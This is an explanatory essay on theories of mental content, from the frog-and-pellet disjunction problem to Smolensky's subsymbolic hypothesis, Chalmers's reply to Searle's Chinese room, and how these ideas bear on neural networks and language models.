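# Mental representation, subconceptual content and neural networks

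## Representation, content and neural networks in the mid-1980s

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or perhaps a machine that is about something other than itself. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a memory of a house is about the house. Much of cognitive science uses such states to explain thinking. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, calls this approach the representational theory of mind. On this theory, thinking is a causal process in which physical items with meaning act on one another, and in people the process takes place in the brain.

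The approach leaves open how a pattern of firing in nerve cells can be about something, such as the weather, when a cell's voltage and position are not about anything. By the mid-1980s philosophers had several rival answers, many of which were based on the assumption that the items with meaning would work much like words. In 1986 a group of psychologists and computer scientists revived the artificial neural network, in which nothing obviously corresponds to a word. This started the debate over what such networks represent, if anything, which now includes language models.

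### Vehicle, content and error

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on a page or activity in a group of nerve cells. Its content is what it conveys about the world, and this determines the conditions under which the representation is correct. Different vehicles can have the same content. For example, a printed English sentence and a spoken German one can both mean that it is raining. A vehicle also doesn't need to have the properties it represents, so the word "red" can be printed in black ink.

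Anything with content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with measles. Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire. If she does not have measles, the spots never meant measles, so they cannot be false. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even if she does not have measles, so it can be false, and the same is true of thoughts.

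Every theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a representation is wrong about what it represents. A state that could not be wrong could not be right either, and so would not represent anything. The theorist therefore has to distinguish what a state is about from whatever happens to cause it. Most of the philosophers in this debate also hold that the explanation may not rely on anything that already has content, such as the intentions of a designer or a teacher, because those intentions would need explaining too.

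What makes a state a representation at all is a separate question from which content it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on the second question. William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea later gave the first much more attention.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have used the frog as a test case for theories of mental representation. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while using magnets to slide objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. They found four main kinds of fibre, each responding to a different aspect of the scene.

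One kind of fibre responded to small dark objects with a curved boundary. It did not fire when the straight edge of a large dark square crossed its part of the visual field, but it did when a corner entered first. It also did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

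The frog's behaviour fits the fibres. It leaps at anything of the right size that moves like an insect, and it will starve among food that keeps still. It will also swallow air-gun pellets, the case around which Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, builds his discussion. So suppose that a black pellet flies past, the frog's visual system goes into the state that normally precedes a snap, and out comes the tongue. Has the frog made a mistake about what was there? That depends on the content of the state, for which there are three main candidates:

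- There is a fly here. The frog is then wrong about the pellet, and would also be wrong about an edible beetle.
- There is food here. The frog is wrong about the pellet but would be right about the beetle.
- There is a small, dark, moving thing here. The frog is right about both, although the pellet will do it no good.

The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, supports neither the first answer nor the second. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so the state represents a fly or a pellet, and the frog is not mistaken when a pellet causes it. Any other cause, such as a scrap of dangled meat, joins the list in the same way, so every apparent error becomes a correct representation. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this point in 1984, named it the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement.

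### Four families of theory

Informational theories begin from the causal link and try to repair it. Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), defined the link strictly. A signal R carries the information that a condition C holds only if, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is exactly 1:

P(C | R, background conditions) = 1

This notion leaves no room for false information, so Dretske added a period of learning. While an animal learns to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the relevant state. The state thereby acquires dogs as its content, and a fox that sets it off afterwards causes an error. Fodor answered that a fox would also have set off the state during the lessons if one had appeared, so one could equally conclude that the animal had learned to recognise dogs or foxes. The proposal also does little to explain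 the frog's case if its detector is innate.

Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause a "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. The state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. In Allen's application of the idea, the frog snaps at pellets only because it snaps at flies, and not the other way round.

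That application is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa about jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would also have stopped the other, so neither link depended on the other in the one-way fashion Fodor needs. The frog seems to be in the same position with flies and pellets, since a change to its eye that removed the response to one would remove the response to the other. Only the response to small, dark, moving things looks basic, and on that reading the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a pellet.

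Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on biological function. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection preserved earlier hearts for pumping. Error, on this view, is a kind of malfunction or mishap, both of which are common in nature. Ruth Millikan worked out the most influential version in 1984. She distinguishes the system that produces a representation from the system that consumes, or responds to, it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. To find the signal's content, one looks at the occasions when ancestral tongue machinery did what it was selected for and asks what had to be true for the snap to work. Food had to be present, so the content is that food is present, and the frog misrepresents the pellet.

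Fodor objected in 1990 that selection does not clearly determine what the frog's visual state represents. Suppose that in the frog's habitat the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at flies then also snaps at small, dark, moving things, and benefits equally, so it is unclear which of the two selection favoured the frog for detecting. Teleosemanticists have given conflicting replies. On Karen Neander's later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a visual system can only have the function of responding to what it is causally sensitive to. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, so the content is that something small, dark and moving is present. On this view the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make errors. Frogs with certain brain damage, for example, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

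The reliance on history creates its own problem. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into being by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on the standard teleosemantic theories his states have no functions and hence no content, although he would talk just as Davidson did. Many people find that hard to accept.

In functional role theories, the content of a state depends on its current role in the system, which consists of what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it helps to produce. The approach works best for logical words. If a thinker moves from "p # q" to "p" and to "q", and from "p" and "q" together to "p # q", then "#" surely means "and". The approach is less informative about the frog, whose state leads to a turn, a snap and little else. That role is the same whether a fly or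 a pellet causes the state. Allen remarks that the frog's state need not figure in any inference that involves "or", so the English phrase "food or pellet" cannot match its content exactly. By the same reasoning, nothing in the frog corresponds to the inferences that distinguish "fly" from "food" in a person.

The usual difficulty with these theories is holism. If every connection between states helps to fix content, then two people who disagree about anything to do with flies have different concepts of a fly, and it is hard to see what they are disagreeing about. If only some connections count, the theory needs a principle for selecting them. Error is also a worry, because a state's tendency to produce snaps at pellets is part of its actual role, and a list of tendencies does not mark any of them as mistaken.

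The oldest idea is that representations resemble what they represent, as pictures do. The standard objection is that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A sitter resembles the portrait but does not represent it. Dennis Stampe added the case of identical twins in 1977. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera.

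Structural correspondence, a more abstract kind of resemblance, works better. Relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The frog's visual system has something like this. Lettvin and colleagues found that the optic fibres end in four sheets in the midbrain, one for each kind of fibre, and that each sheet forms a continuous map of the retina. Neighbouring points in a sheet correspond to neighbouring points in the image, which plausibly explains how the frog's state is about one place rather than another. It does not explain how the state represents what is at that place, since a pellet and a fly at the same spot would activate the same part of the map.

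Theorists can also combine these ideas, as Millikan does when she requires a systematic mapping between a set of signals and the conditions they represent. In a honey bee's dance, for example, the length and direction of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and the other bees find the nectar only if that correspondence holds.

Someone who rejects the verdict of any of the four approaches is not compelled to accept it. Allen concludes that a theory of content should be judged by the success of the sciences that use it, and he doubts that the frog is a good test, since no scientific controversy depends on exactly how the content of its signals is worded. He seems right about the frog, but the example is still useful for seeing what each theorist has to add to a bare causal link to make error possible.

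### The symbolic picture of mind

A theory of content has to apply to some kind of vehicle, and in the early 1980s the usual candidates were symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, set out the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns it can join into larger expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. Newell and Simon claimed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. A digital computer is the obvious example, and they held that the human mind is another.

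Fodor had defended a related view in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that people think in an inner language distinct from any spoken language. It has simple symbols and rules for combining them, and the meaning of an inner sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Mental processes operate on these sentences using only their form. For example, a rule might derive "p" from any expression of the form "p and q", so that "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" yields "Fred likes broccoli". Applying the rule requires no information about Fred or vegetables. If the rules fit the meanings of the symbols, a purely mechanical process will derive true sentences from true ones.

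This division of labour suited the theories of content. Computation would explain how thoughts follow one another, and an informational or teleosemantic theory would explain why a given inner symbol stands for flies. But John Searle had argued in 1980 that a program could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding any of them.

### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number often between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, which is also a number. Activity in the sending unit tends to raise the receiving unit's activation if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. Units usually form layers. The input layer receives the data, the output layer gives the result, and any layers in between are hidden layers.

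To find its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. Most networks also add a constant, the bias. The unit then passes the total through an activation function, which in many networks of the 1980s was an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A hypothetical hidden unit has three inputs, for how small, dark and mobile an object is. The inputs are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, the weights are 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the bias is −2.5. The products are 1.2, 0.72 and 2.0, which add up to 3.92. Adding the bias gives 1.42, which the curve turns into an output of about 0.81. If the object stops moving, the third input falls to 0, the total to −0.58 and the output to about 0.36. An activation vector lists the activations of a group of units at one moment. Here the input vector is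 (1.0, 0.9, 1.0), and a hidden layer of a hundred units would have a vector of a hundred numbers.

Hidden layers matter because networks without them cannot do some very simple things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who later worked on the frog paper, showed in 1943 that neuron-like units could carry out logical operations, and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with only input and output units cannot compute "p or q but not both". The output unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold must be at least 0. It must switch on for p alone and for q alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly switches on for p and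 q together. Two hidden units solve the problem. One switches on for "p or q" and activates the output, and the other switches on for "p and q" and suppresses it.

Setting weights by hand is hopeless in a large network, so researchers use a learning rule. They start with random weights, present an example, compare the output with the correct answer and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a connection into an output unit, the simple version, the delta rule, is:

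change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit

If the hidden unit above, at 0.81, feeds an output unit that outputs 0.7 when it should output 1, a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weight between them by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.024. Weights leading into a hidden unit are harder to adjust, because nobody has specified what that unit's output should be. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the solution, called backpropagation, in 1986. The procedure works backwards from the output, assigning each hidden unit a share of the error based on the strength of its connections to the units that were wrong and how sensitive its own output was to a small change in its input. The weights leading into the hidden unit then change in proportion to that share. After many thousands of such adjustments, the network may handle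 examples that were not in its training data.

The programmer decides what the input and output units stand for. In a network that classifies animals, one input unit might stand for having hooves and one output unit for horses. This is a localist representation, in which each unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can stand for ten things in a localist scheme, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Damage to a few units in a distributed scheme also tends to weaken performance overall rather than wipe out one item.

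Designers do not assign meanings to the hidden units, and training tends to produce distributed patterns of activity across them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn English spelling into a code for a speech synthesiser. The trained network handled consonants and vowels differently, with a characteristic pattern of activity across the whole hidden layer for each, rather than a dedicated unit.

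A modern language model is a much larger network of the same general kind. Its software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers learned in training. These lists, called vectors, pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates from the text itself how much each earlier token should contribute to the vector at the current position, and hidden units then transform the result. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on an enormous quantity of text compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights by backpropagation. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word of simple sentences, with a vocabulary of 23 words. Developers today usually train the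 model further to shape how it answers people.

Engineers routinely call the vectors inside such a model "representations". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as useful shorthand for an internal encoding, but they point out that the disjunction problem applies to trained models as much as to animals. A hidden state may correlate with many things at once, and the correlation alone does not determine which of them it represents. With the frog, philosophers could at least agree to discuss one signal and argue over its meaning. In NETtalk, it is also unclear whether the vehicle is a single unit's activity, the pattern across the hidden layer, or the weights that produce the pattern. The content might be "vowel" or something much finer for which English has no word.

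## Computation below the level of concepts, 1988–1992

Any representation of a vowel in NETtalk's hidden layer must be a pattern across many units, because no single hidden unit stands for vowels. Two papers from the early debate over connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind, disagreed about whether each unit in such a pattern also stands for something. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, took a unit to stand for a property finer than the concepts people consciously use. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, held that single units stand for nothing, and used this to defend networks against John Searle's argument that no program can understand.

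### Three levels of description

Smolensky, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, began with the difference between beginners and experts. A beginning physics student solves a problem by consciously applying rules, such as "voltage equals current times resistance". An experienced physicist often sees the answer without going through any steps. Artificial intelligence researchers had traditionally assumed that the physicist still applies the same kind of rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky called the approach based on this assumption the symbolic paradigm. He accepted its account of deliberate rule-following but not of intuition, in which he included perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance. Programs that relied on explicit rules had proved brittle, common sense had been very hard to write down as rules, and researchers had learned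 almost nothing from the approach about how the brain stores knowledge.

He distinguished three levels at which one can describe a mind:

- The conceptual level contains the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as the words "go" and "went" for someone forming a past tense.
- The subconceptual level contains the activities of single units in a network and the weights between them.
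- The neural level contains nerve cells and their connections.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense illustrates the difference between the conceptual and subconceptual levels. The network receives a code for a verb's sounds and produces one for the sounds of its past tense. An observer would describe it as turning "go" into "went". But its units stand for phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is a large pattern of activity over these units.

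Smolensky thought it was a mistake to treat neural networks as models of the brain, as many people did. Neurons have positions in space, send discrete pulses over long distances and use many types of signal, whereas the units in a typical network have no position and exchange numbers of a single type. He therefore placed the subconceptual level between the neural and conceptual levels. A network computes more like a brain than like a rule-based program, but the meanings of its units are closer to ordinary concepts, because modellers usually adapt them from existing theories of the task, as Rumelhart and McClelland did with phonetics.

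### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky's main hypothesis about intuition has three parts:

- The state of the system at any moment is an activation vector. A differential equation governs how the vector changes, and the weights in that equation are the system's knowledge.
- The concepts people consciously use correspond to complex distributed patterns of activity.
- A description of the system that is "complete, formal, and precise" is generally tractable only at the subconceptual level.

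Smolensky made the controversial prediction that any description of a network's behaviour in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or only approximately true, much as Newton's laws are only approximately true if quantum mechanics is correct. Digital computers and networks can compute the same things, since each can simulate the other. But if a network merely carried out a symbolic program, the program would describe its behaviour exactly, and psychologists could ignore the units. Smolensky accepted that this would be a defeat for his side.

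He illustrated this with a network that he and Mary Riley had built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. Some units represented whether each quantity had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the other units represented a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The connections acted as soft constraints, any one of which could be outweighed by others. No single unit or connection contained Ohm's law, but the network was certain to reach the correct answer if it had a well-posed question and unlimited time. If the question contained inconsistent information, the network satisfied as many constraints as it could, whereas a strictly logical system could derive any conclusion. The network therefore obeyed Ohm's law exactly under ideal conditions and approximately otherwise.

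The circuit network, whose designers built in its knowledge by hand, shows that a system can have the kind of structure Smolensky describes. It is not evidence that people have this structure, and Smolensky did not claim it was. He aimed to state the hypothesis clearly and thought that a substantial empirical test was at least ten years away.

### Coffee in a cup

If concepts correspond to patterns, one should be able to find the pattern for a particular concept. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. The remainder should represent coffee.

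Smolensky worked through the suggestion with an imaginary set of microfeatures, the fine-grained properties that his units stand for. In the table, 1 means that the unit for a microfeature is active and 0 means that it is inactive.

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
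| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the subtraction, some of the remaining features still depend on the cup. The curved sides and bottom are the shape of the inside of a cup, and the porcelain is the cup's material, so the remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can, a man or a tree with coffee would give a different result in each case. The remainder for the tree would presumably concern berries on a branch and include nothing hot or liquid.

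Smolensky concluded that the network represents coffee with a family of vectors, similar enough for the network to process them in similar ways, rather than with a single vector. Context changes the representation itself, whereas in a symbolic program the symbol COFFEE stays the same and its context consists of the other symbols around it. The division into parts is also only approximate, since "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the combination of coffee and cup rather than to either alone.

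The result depends on the choice of microfeatures. If the list had included "contains caffeine", that unit would have remained active after every subtraction, and one could have called it the context-free symbol for coffee. The example therefore shows that a distributed representation can vary with context, but not that it has to. Smolensky also admitted that these microfeatures are not really subconceptual, since anyone might describe coffee as a hot liquid. In his reply to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, he agreed that the representations networks develop on their hidden units tend to depend on context much more than those in his example. He was also developing a method based on tensor products to address a separate dispute over whether such patterns can do everything that the parts of a sentence do.

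In 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues built a network from people's descriptions of imaginary rooms. The descriptions used 40 features, such as whether the room had a ceiling or contained a toilet. The researchers gave each feature one unit and calculated the weights from the answers. When they switched on the units for ceiling and oven, the network settled into a state in which the units for coffee cup and coffee pot were also on, but those for fireplace and computer were off. The network had no unit for "bathroom" or "office". The typical bathroom was a pattern that satisfied the constraints set by the weights better than similar patterns did, such as the same pattern without a bathtub. The network behaved as if it had a concept of a bathroom, but the concept appeared only in a higher-level description of its behaviour.

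### Accuracy without a faulty part

Smolensky also proposed that a system's internal states represent its environment accurately to the extent that the system meets its goals there. He used "goal" in a minimal sense that applies even to a cockroach, which keeps its intake of food and oxygen within narrow limits in many different surroundings. For a network that predicts missing information, a state is accurate to the extent that it leads to correct predictions.

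This proposal allows for error, as a theory of content must. A frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to feed itself, so something in it was inaccurate. But Smolensky held that in general one cannot assign the failure to a particular state, because each state is part of a large system of causes. The proposal also explains more about accuracy than about content. On this view, a state matches "the corresponding environmental state" when things go well, but the proposal doesn't specify which of the many conditions present is the corresponding one. When a frog catches a fly, it could be the presence of a fly, of food, or of a small, dark, moving thing.

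### Three commentaries

The journal printed Smolensky's article with a large number of commentaries and his reply. The philosopher Carol Cleland argued that concepts could consist entirely of patterns over units and still provide the best explanations. She used Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg slightly less than an inch wide, which fits through a square hole an inch wide but not through a round hole an inch in diameter. The explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too big for the round hole. The laws governing their particles don't help explain this, even if someone could derive the result from them.

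Smolensky largely agreed, replying that the higher-level theory has priority in explaining most phenomena in its domain. The lower level is complete only in the sense that quantum mechanics applies in principle to everything, whereas Newtonian mechanics does not. This preserves more of traditional psychology than the subsymbolic hypothesis might seem to.

Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields attacked the hypothesis itself. They argued that if the rules for the units are exact and there is a fixed mapping from patterns to concepts, anyone with enough time could calculate the system's behaviour in terms of concepts as precisely as they liked. Smolensky answered that they had overlooked the word "tractable", and that such a description counts only if scientists can use it to build models, make predictions and give explanations. He added that the mapping is imprecise, as the coffee example was supposed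 to show. The appeal to tractability is the weaker answer, because what is tractable depends partly on the computers and mathematics available. An imprecise mapping would be a fact about the network, but his only evidence for it here was an imaginary case.

Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton thought Smolensky was tempted to treat symbols as not quite real. They suggested that a brain might really manipulate symbols by carrying out subsymbolic operations, just as a person can enter into a contract by signing a document. The contract is as real as the signature. Smolensky agreed that symbols are not eliminated by emerging from a network, but he could not see how the comparison would work. A signature has its effects because people recognise it and act accordingly, and he asked what would recognise a pattern of activity. One possible answer is what Ruth Millikan's theory calls the consumer, the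 part of the system that responds to a representation. Later layers of a network might do this job, although neither side suggested it.

### Searle's argument and the content it concerns

In 1980 Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with the program written out as a set of English rules. He receives pieces of paper with Chinese characters on them, follows the rules, and passes other characters out. The people outside get sensible answers, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running the program would understand no more than he does. The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese.

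Searle later reduced the argument to three axioms, in which "syntax" means the formal rules a system follows and "semantics" means what its states are about:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Computer programs are entirely defined by their formal, or syntactic, structure.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for having a mind. Chalmers concentrated on this version of the argument. He did not endorse it, but he thought a strong intuition lay behind the first axiom and wanted to find out which kinds of system it threatened.

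The argument concerns only one kind of content. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound that looks and tastes like water. When people there think about what they call "water", they are thinking about that compound, even if everything relevant inside them is the same as in people on Earth. Content that depends on the environment in this way is called wide. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so the people on both planets share it.

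Searle had narrow content in mind. He held that if he were a brain in a vat he could have exactly the same mental states, although most of his beliefs would be false. Chalmers points out that this blocks the reply that a computer would understand if engineers gave it cameras and arms. Such connections might help to give its states wide content, but narrow content cannot depend on them. Causal and teleosemantic theories cannot explain narrow content either, since they appeal to a state's causes in the environment or to its history. Someone who thinks that all content is wide will not accept the terms of Searle's argument, but Chalmers accepted them to see whether the argument could be answered by appeal to neural networks.

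### What makes a system symbolic

Searle's axioms apply to all programs, and most neural networks run as programs on ordinary computers, so connectionists could not escape his argument just by saying that networks have no symbols. Chalmers traced the confusion to two meanings of "symbol". The word can mean an item that a computation operates on, such as a 0 or 1 in a computer, whether or not it represents anything. It can also mean an item that represents something.

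He used these two meanings to redefine the difference between the approaches. A symbolic system computes over the same items that do the representing, while a subsymbolic system computes over smaller items. For example, a program in LISP, a programming language long popular in artificial intelligence, might store the fact that Clyde is an elephant as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT). The program operates on the atoms CLYDE and ELEPHANT, which are basic symbols in LISP, and its programmer interprets these same atoms as standing for Clyde and for elephants. A distributed network computes over units and connections, but its representations are patterns across many units.

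This definition doesn't depend on the hardware. A localist network with a unit for elephants counts as symbolic even though it consists of units and weighted connections, while a distributed network is subsymbolic even when a conventional computer simulates it. This agrees with Smolensky's view that the approaches differ in more than machinery.

Chalmers added the condition that a system is truly subsymbolic only if one cannot redescribe it as carrying out a symbolic computation at a higher level. This answers the objection that LISP is subsymbolic too, since the computer stores the atom ELEPHANT as a string of bits, perhaps eight of them, and no single bit stands for an elephant. Chalmers argued that the bits have no separate effects on the computation. The program always handles them together, and they serve only to distinguish this atom from the others, so any other string would do. In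 a distributed representation, however, each unit has its own connections and makes its own contribution to what happens next.

### The swap argument

The treatment of the bits leads to Chalmers's main argument. A programmer could swap the names ELEPHANT and APPLE throughout a LISP program, and it would work exactly as before. Nothing about the atom itself connects it with elephants rather than apples. This seems to be why Searle's first axiom is attractive. The atoms are featureless, and it is hard to see how moving them around could give them meaning.

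If a network's learned patterns for "elephant" and "dog" were swapped, however, the network would no longer work properly. Changing the weights to compensate would disrupt its other representations, which depend on the same weights. Chalmers concluded that a pattern's internal structure partly determines what it represents. This structure also helps to explain how networks generalise. A trained network gives a new example a pattern like those it gives similar things, so it tends to treat the example appropriately.

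Chalmers argued that the first axiom is false as it stands. The brain also follows rules, namely the laws of physics, and neurons fire without regard to what anything means, yet brains have content. The axiom is plausible for sentences because grammar operates on words, which also have meaning. He therefore suggested a weaker version, that syntax at a certain level is never sufficient for semantics at the same level. This version counts against symbolic systems, in which the two levels coincide, but does not apply to subsymbolic systems, because their rules operate on units and their content, if they have any, belongs to patterns.

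Chalmers considered several replies on behalf of symbolic systems. One was that an expression such as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) also has internal structure. He agreed, but said that this structure shows only how the parts fit together, and that most of the expression's meaning has to come from the parts, which have no meaning of their own. He was more sympathetic to the idea that atoms get their content from how they interact with each other, as functional role theories hold. He thought it would then make more sense to attribute content to the patterns of interaction than to single atoms, which would bring symbolic systems closer to networks.

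### The Chinese gym

In a 1990 article, Searle extended his Chinese room argument to neural networks. He replaced the room with a gym full of people who speak only English. Each person acts as a unit or a connection, and together they produce correct answers to questions in Chinese. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle claimed that the system as a whole has no way of learning what the words mean.

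Copeland's *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993) describes in more detail how the gym might work. The people in it hand each other green tokens for excitatory connections and red ones for inhibitory connections. The number of tokens represents the connection's weight, and each person has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. During training, an instructor shouts corrections to the lists.

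Copeland found two faulty steps in the argument. Searle infers that the gym doesn't understand Chinese from the premise that no individual in it does. Copeland had already criticised the original argument for the same reason, pointing out that a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Searle had tried to avoid this problem in the original case by having the man memorise all the rules, so that the whole system is inside him. He then assumed that if the man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can. Copeland replied with a story about kidnappers who install a theorem-proving program in a small area of a man's brain and connect it to a screen. Part of the man can now prove theorems that he finds meaningless.

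The other faulty step is to infer that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the gym simulating it doesn't. Searle himself had often insisted that a simulation need not share the abilities of what it simulates. A simulated storm, for example, makes nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a gym that understands nothing may simulate a network that does understand. Copeland allowed that if thinking is computation, a sufficiently exact simulation of a system that understands Chinese must understand it too. But he thought it absurd to suppose that people could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections.

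That estimate now looks far too high, since language models with a few billion weights can answer questions in Chinese. A gym that simulated one of these models would still have to carry out billions of steps for each word, but the objection that it is impractical has lost some of its force. The objection about parts and wholes is as strong as before, because the people in the gym correspond to units, and on Chalmers's account nobody should expect units to understand anything. Neither objection shows that the network understands. Copeland explicitly did not claim that the original system understands, only that Searle's argument gives no reason to deny it.

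### Whether internal structure fixes content

A small made-up network suggests that a pattern is tied to its content more loosely than it appears from the swap argument, which is supposed to show that patterns are tied to their content more closely than labels are. The network has two hidden units and gives "elephant" the pattern (0.9, 0.2) and "dog" the pattern (0.2, 0.9). An output unit receives input from them through weights of 2 and −1, so its input for "elephant" is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the two hidden units trade places, taking all their connections with them, "elephant" and "dog" exchange patterns. The weights are now −1 and 2, so the input for "elephant" is still −1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.6, and the network does exactly what it did before.

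So two patterns can sometimes be exchanged without affecting behaviour, provided that everything else changes to match. Renaming an atom in LISP also works only if the programmer does it throughout the program. But in the network "horse" had to change as well, to (0.6, 0.7), whereas the LISP programmer can leave HORSE alone. The relations between the network's patterns stay the same, with "horse" closer to "elephant" than to "dog" both before and after the exchange. If content depends on anything inside this network, it seems to depend on these relations and on the weights, rather than on any pattern by itself. That is close to the functional role reply that Chalmers offered to defenders of symbols.

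The relations may also fit more than one subject. The two numbers could be the size and tameness of three animals or the rainfall and temperature of three cities. A network trained on the cities might end up with the same vectors and weights, and nothing inside it would then distinguish it from the network trained on animals. A larger network with thousands of patterns would fit fewer subjects, but Chalmers gave no argument that it would fit only one. This is an instance of a general objection that structure cannot determine content because too many subjects share the same structure.

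If the narrow content is whatever the two networks have in common, it is very abstract and includes nothing about elephants. Chalmers suggested that a complete theory might need two factors, with internal structure accounting for narrow content and causal connections to the world accounting for wide content. On that view, the network trained on animals is about elephants partly because elephants affected it. The swap argument then explains why a pattern is a better candidate for having content than a label is, but not which content the pattern has.

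### Units with content and units without

Chalmers relied on Smolensky for his account of connectionism, but their views of the single unit conflict. In the coffee example, a unit stands for "hot liquid". The network computes over this unit, and the unit also represents something, so it meets Chalmers's definition of a symbol. The same is true of the units in the network that describes rooms. One could call that network symbolic with respect to toilets and ceilings and subsymbolic with respect to bathrooms, but Chalmers's definition does not include this relative sense.

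The conflict affects Chalmers's answer to Searle. If the bathroom pattern is just a collection of units for "contains a toilet" and the like, its meaning would come from its parts, as it does in the expression about Clyde. The weaker axiom implies that the computation alone could not have given those parts their meaning. Chalmers therefore needs patterns whose content does not derive from the content of single units. Hidden units that have learned something too obscure to interpret would support his argument better than Smolensky's microfeatures. Which description fits a trained network is partly an empirical question, which researchers now study by looking for features, or meaningful directions in activation space.

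Language models contain both kinds of item compared in the swap argument. Each token in the vocabulary has a number. "Elephant" might be 4,817 and "apple" 902. The model uses the number only to look up the token's embedding and to identify the token in its output. If an engineer swapped the two numbers everywhere and moved the embeddings and output weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the numbers are arbitrary labels, like ELEPHANT and APPLE in LISP.

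The embeddings are not arbitrary in this way, because if the engineer exchanged only the two embeddings, the model would process a sentence about an elephant as though it were about an apple. Unlike the eight bits of a LISP atom, the numbers in an embedding also have separate effects, since the model multiplies each by its own weights. A language model is therefore subsymbolic by Chalmers's definition, unless some higher-level symbolic description captures its processing completely. If it is subsymbolic, the weaker version of Searle's axiom does not apply to it.

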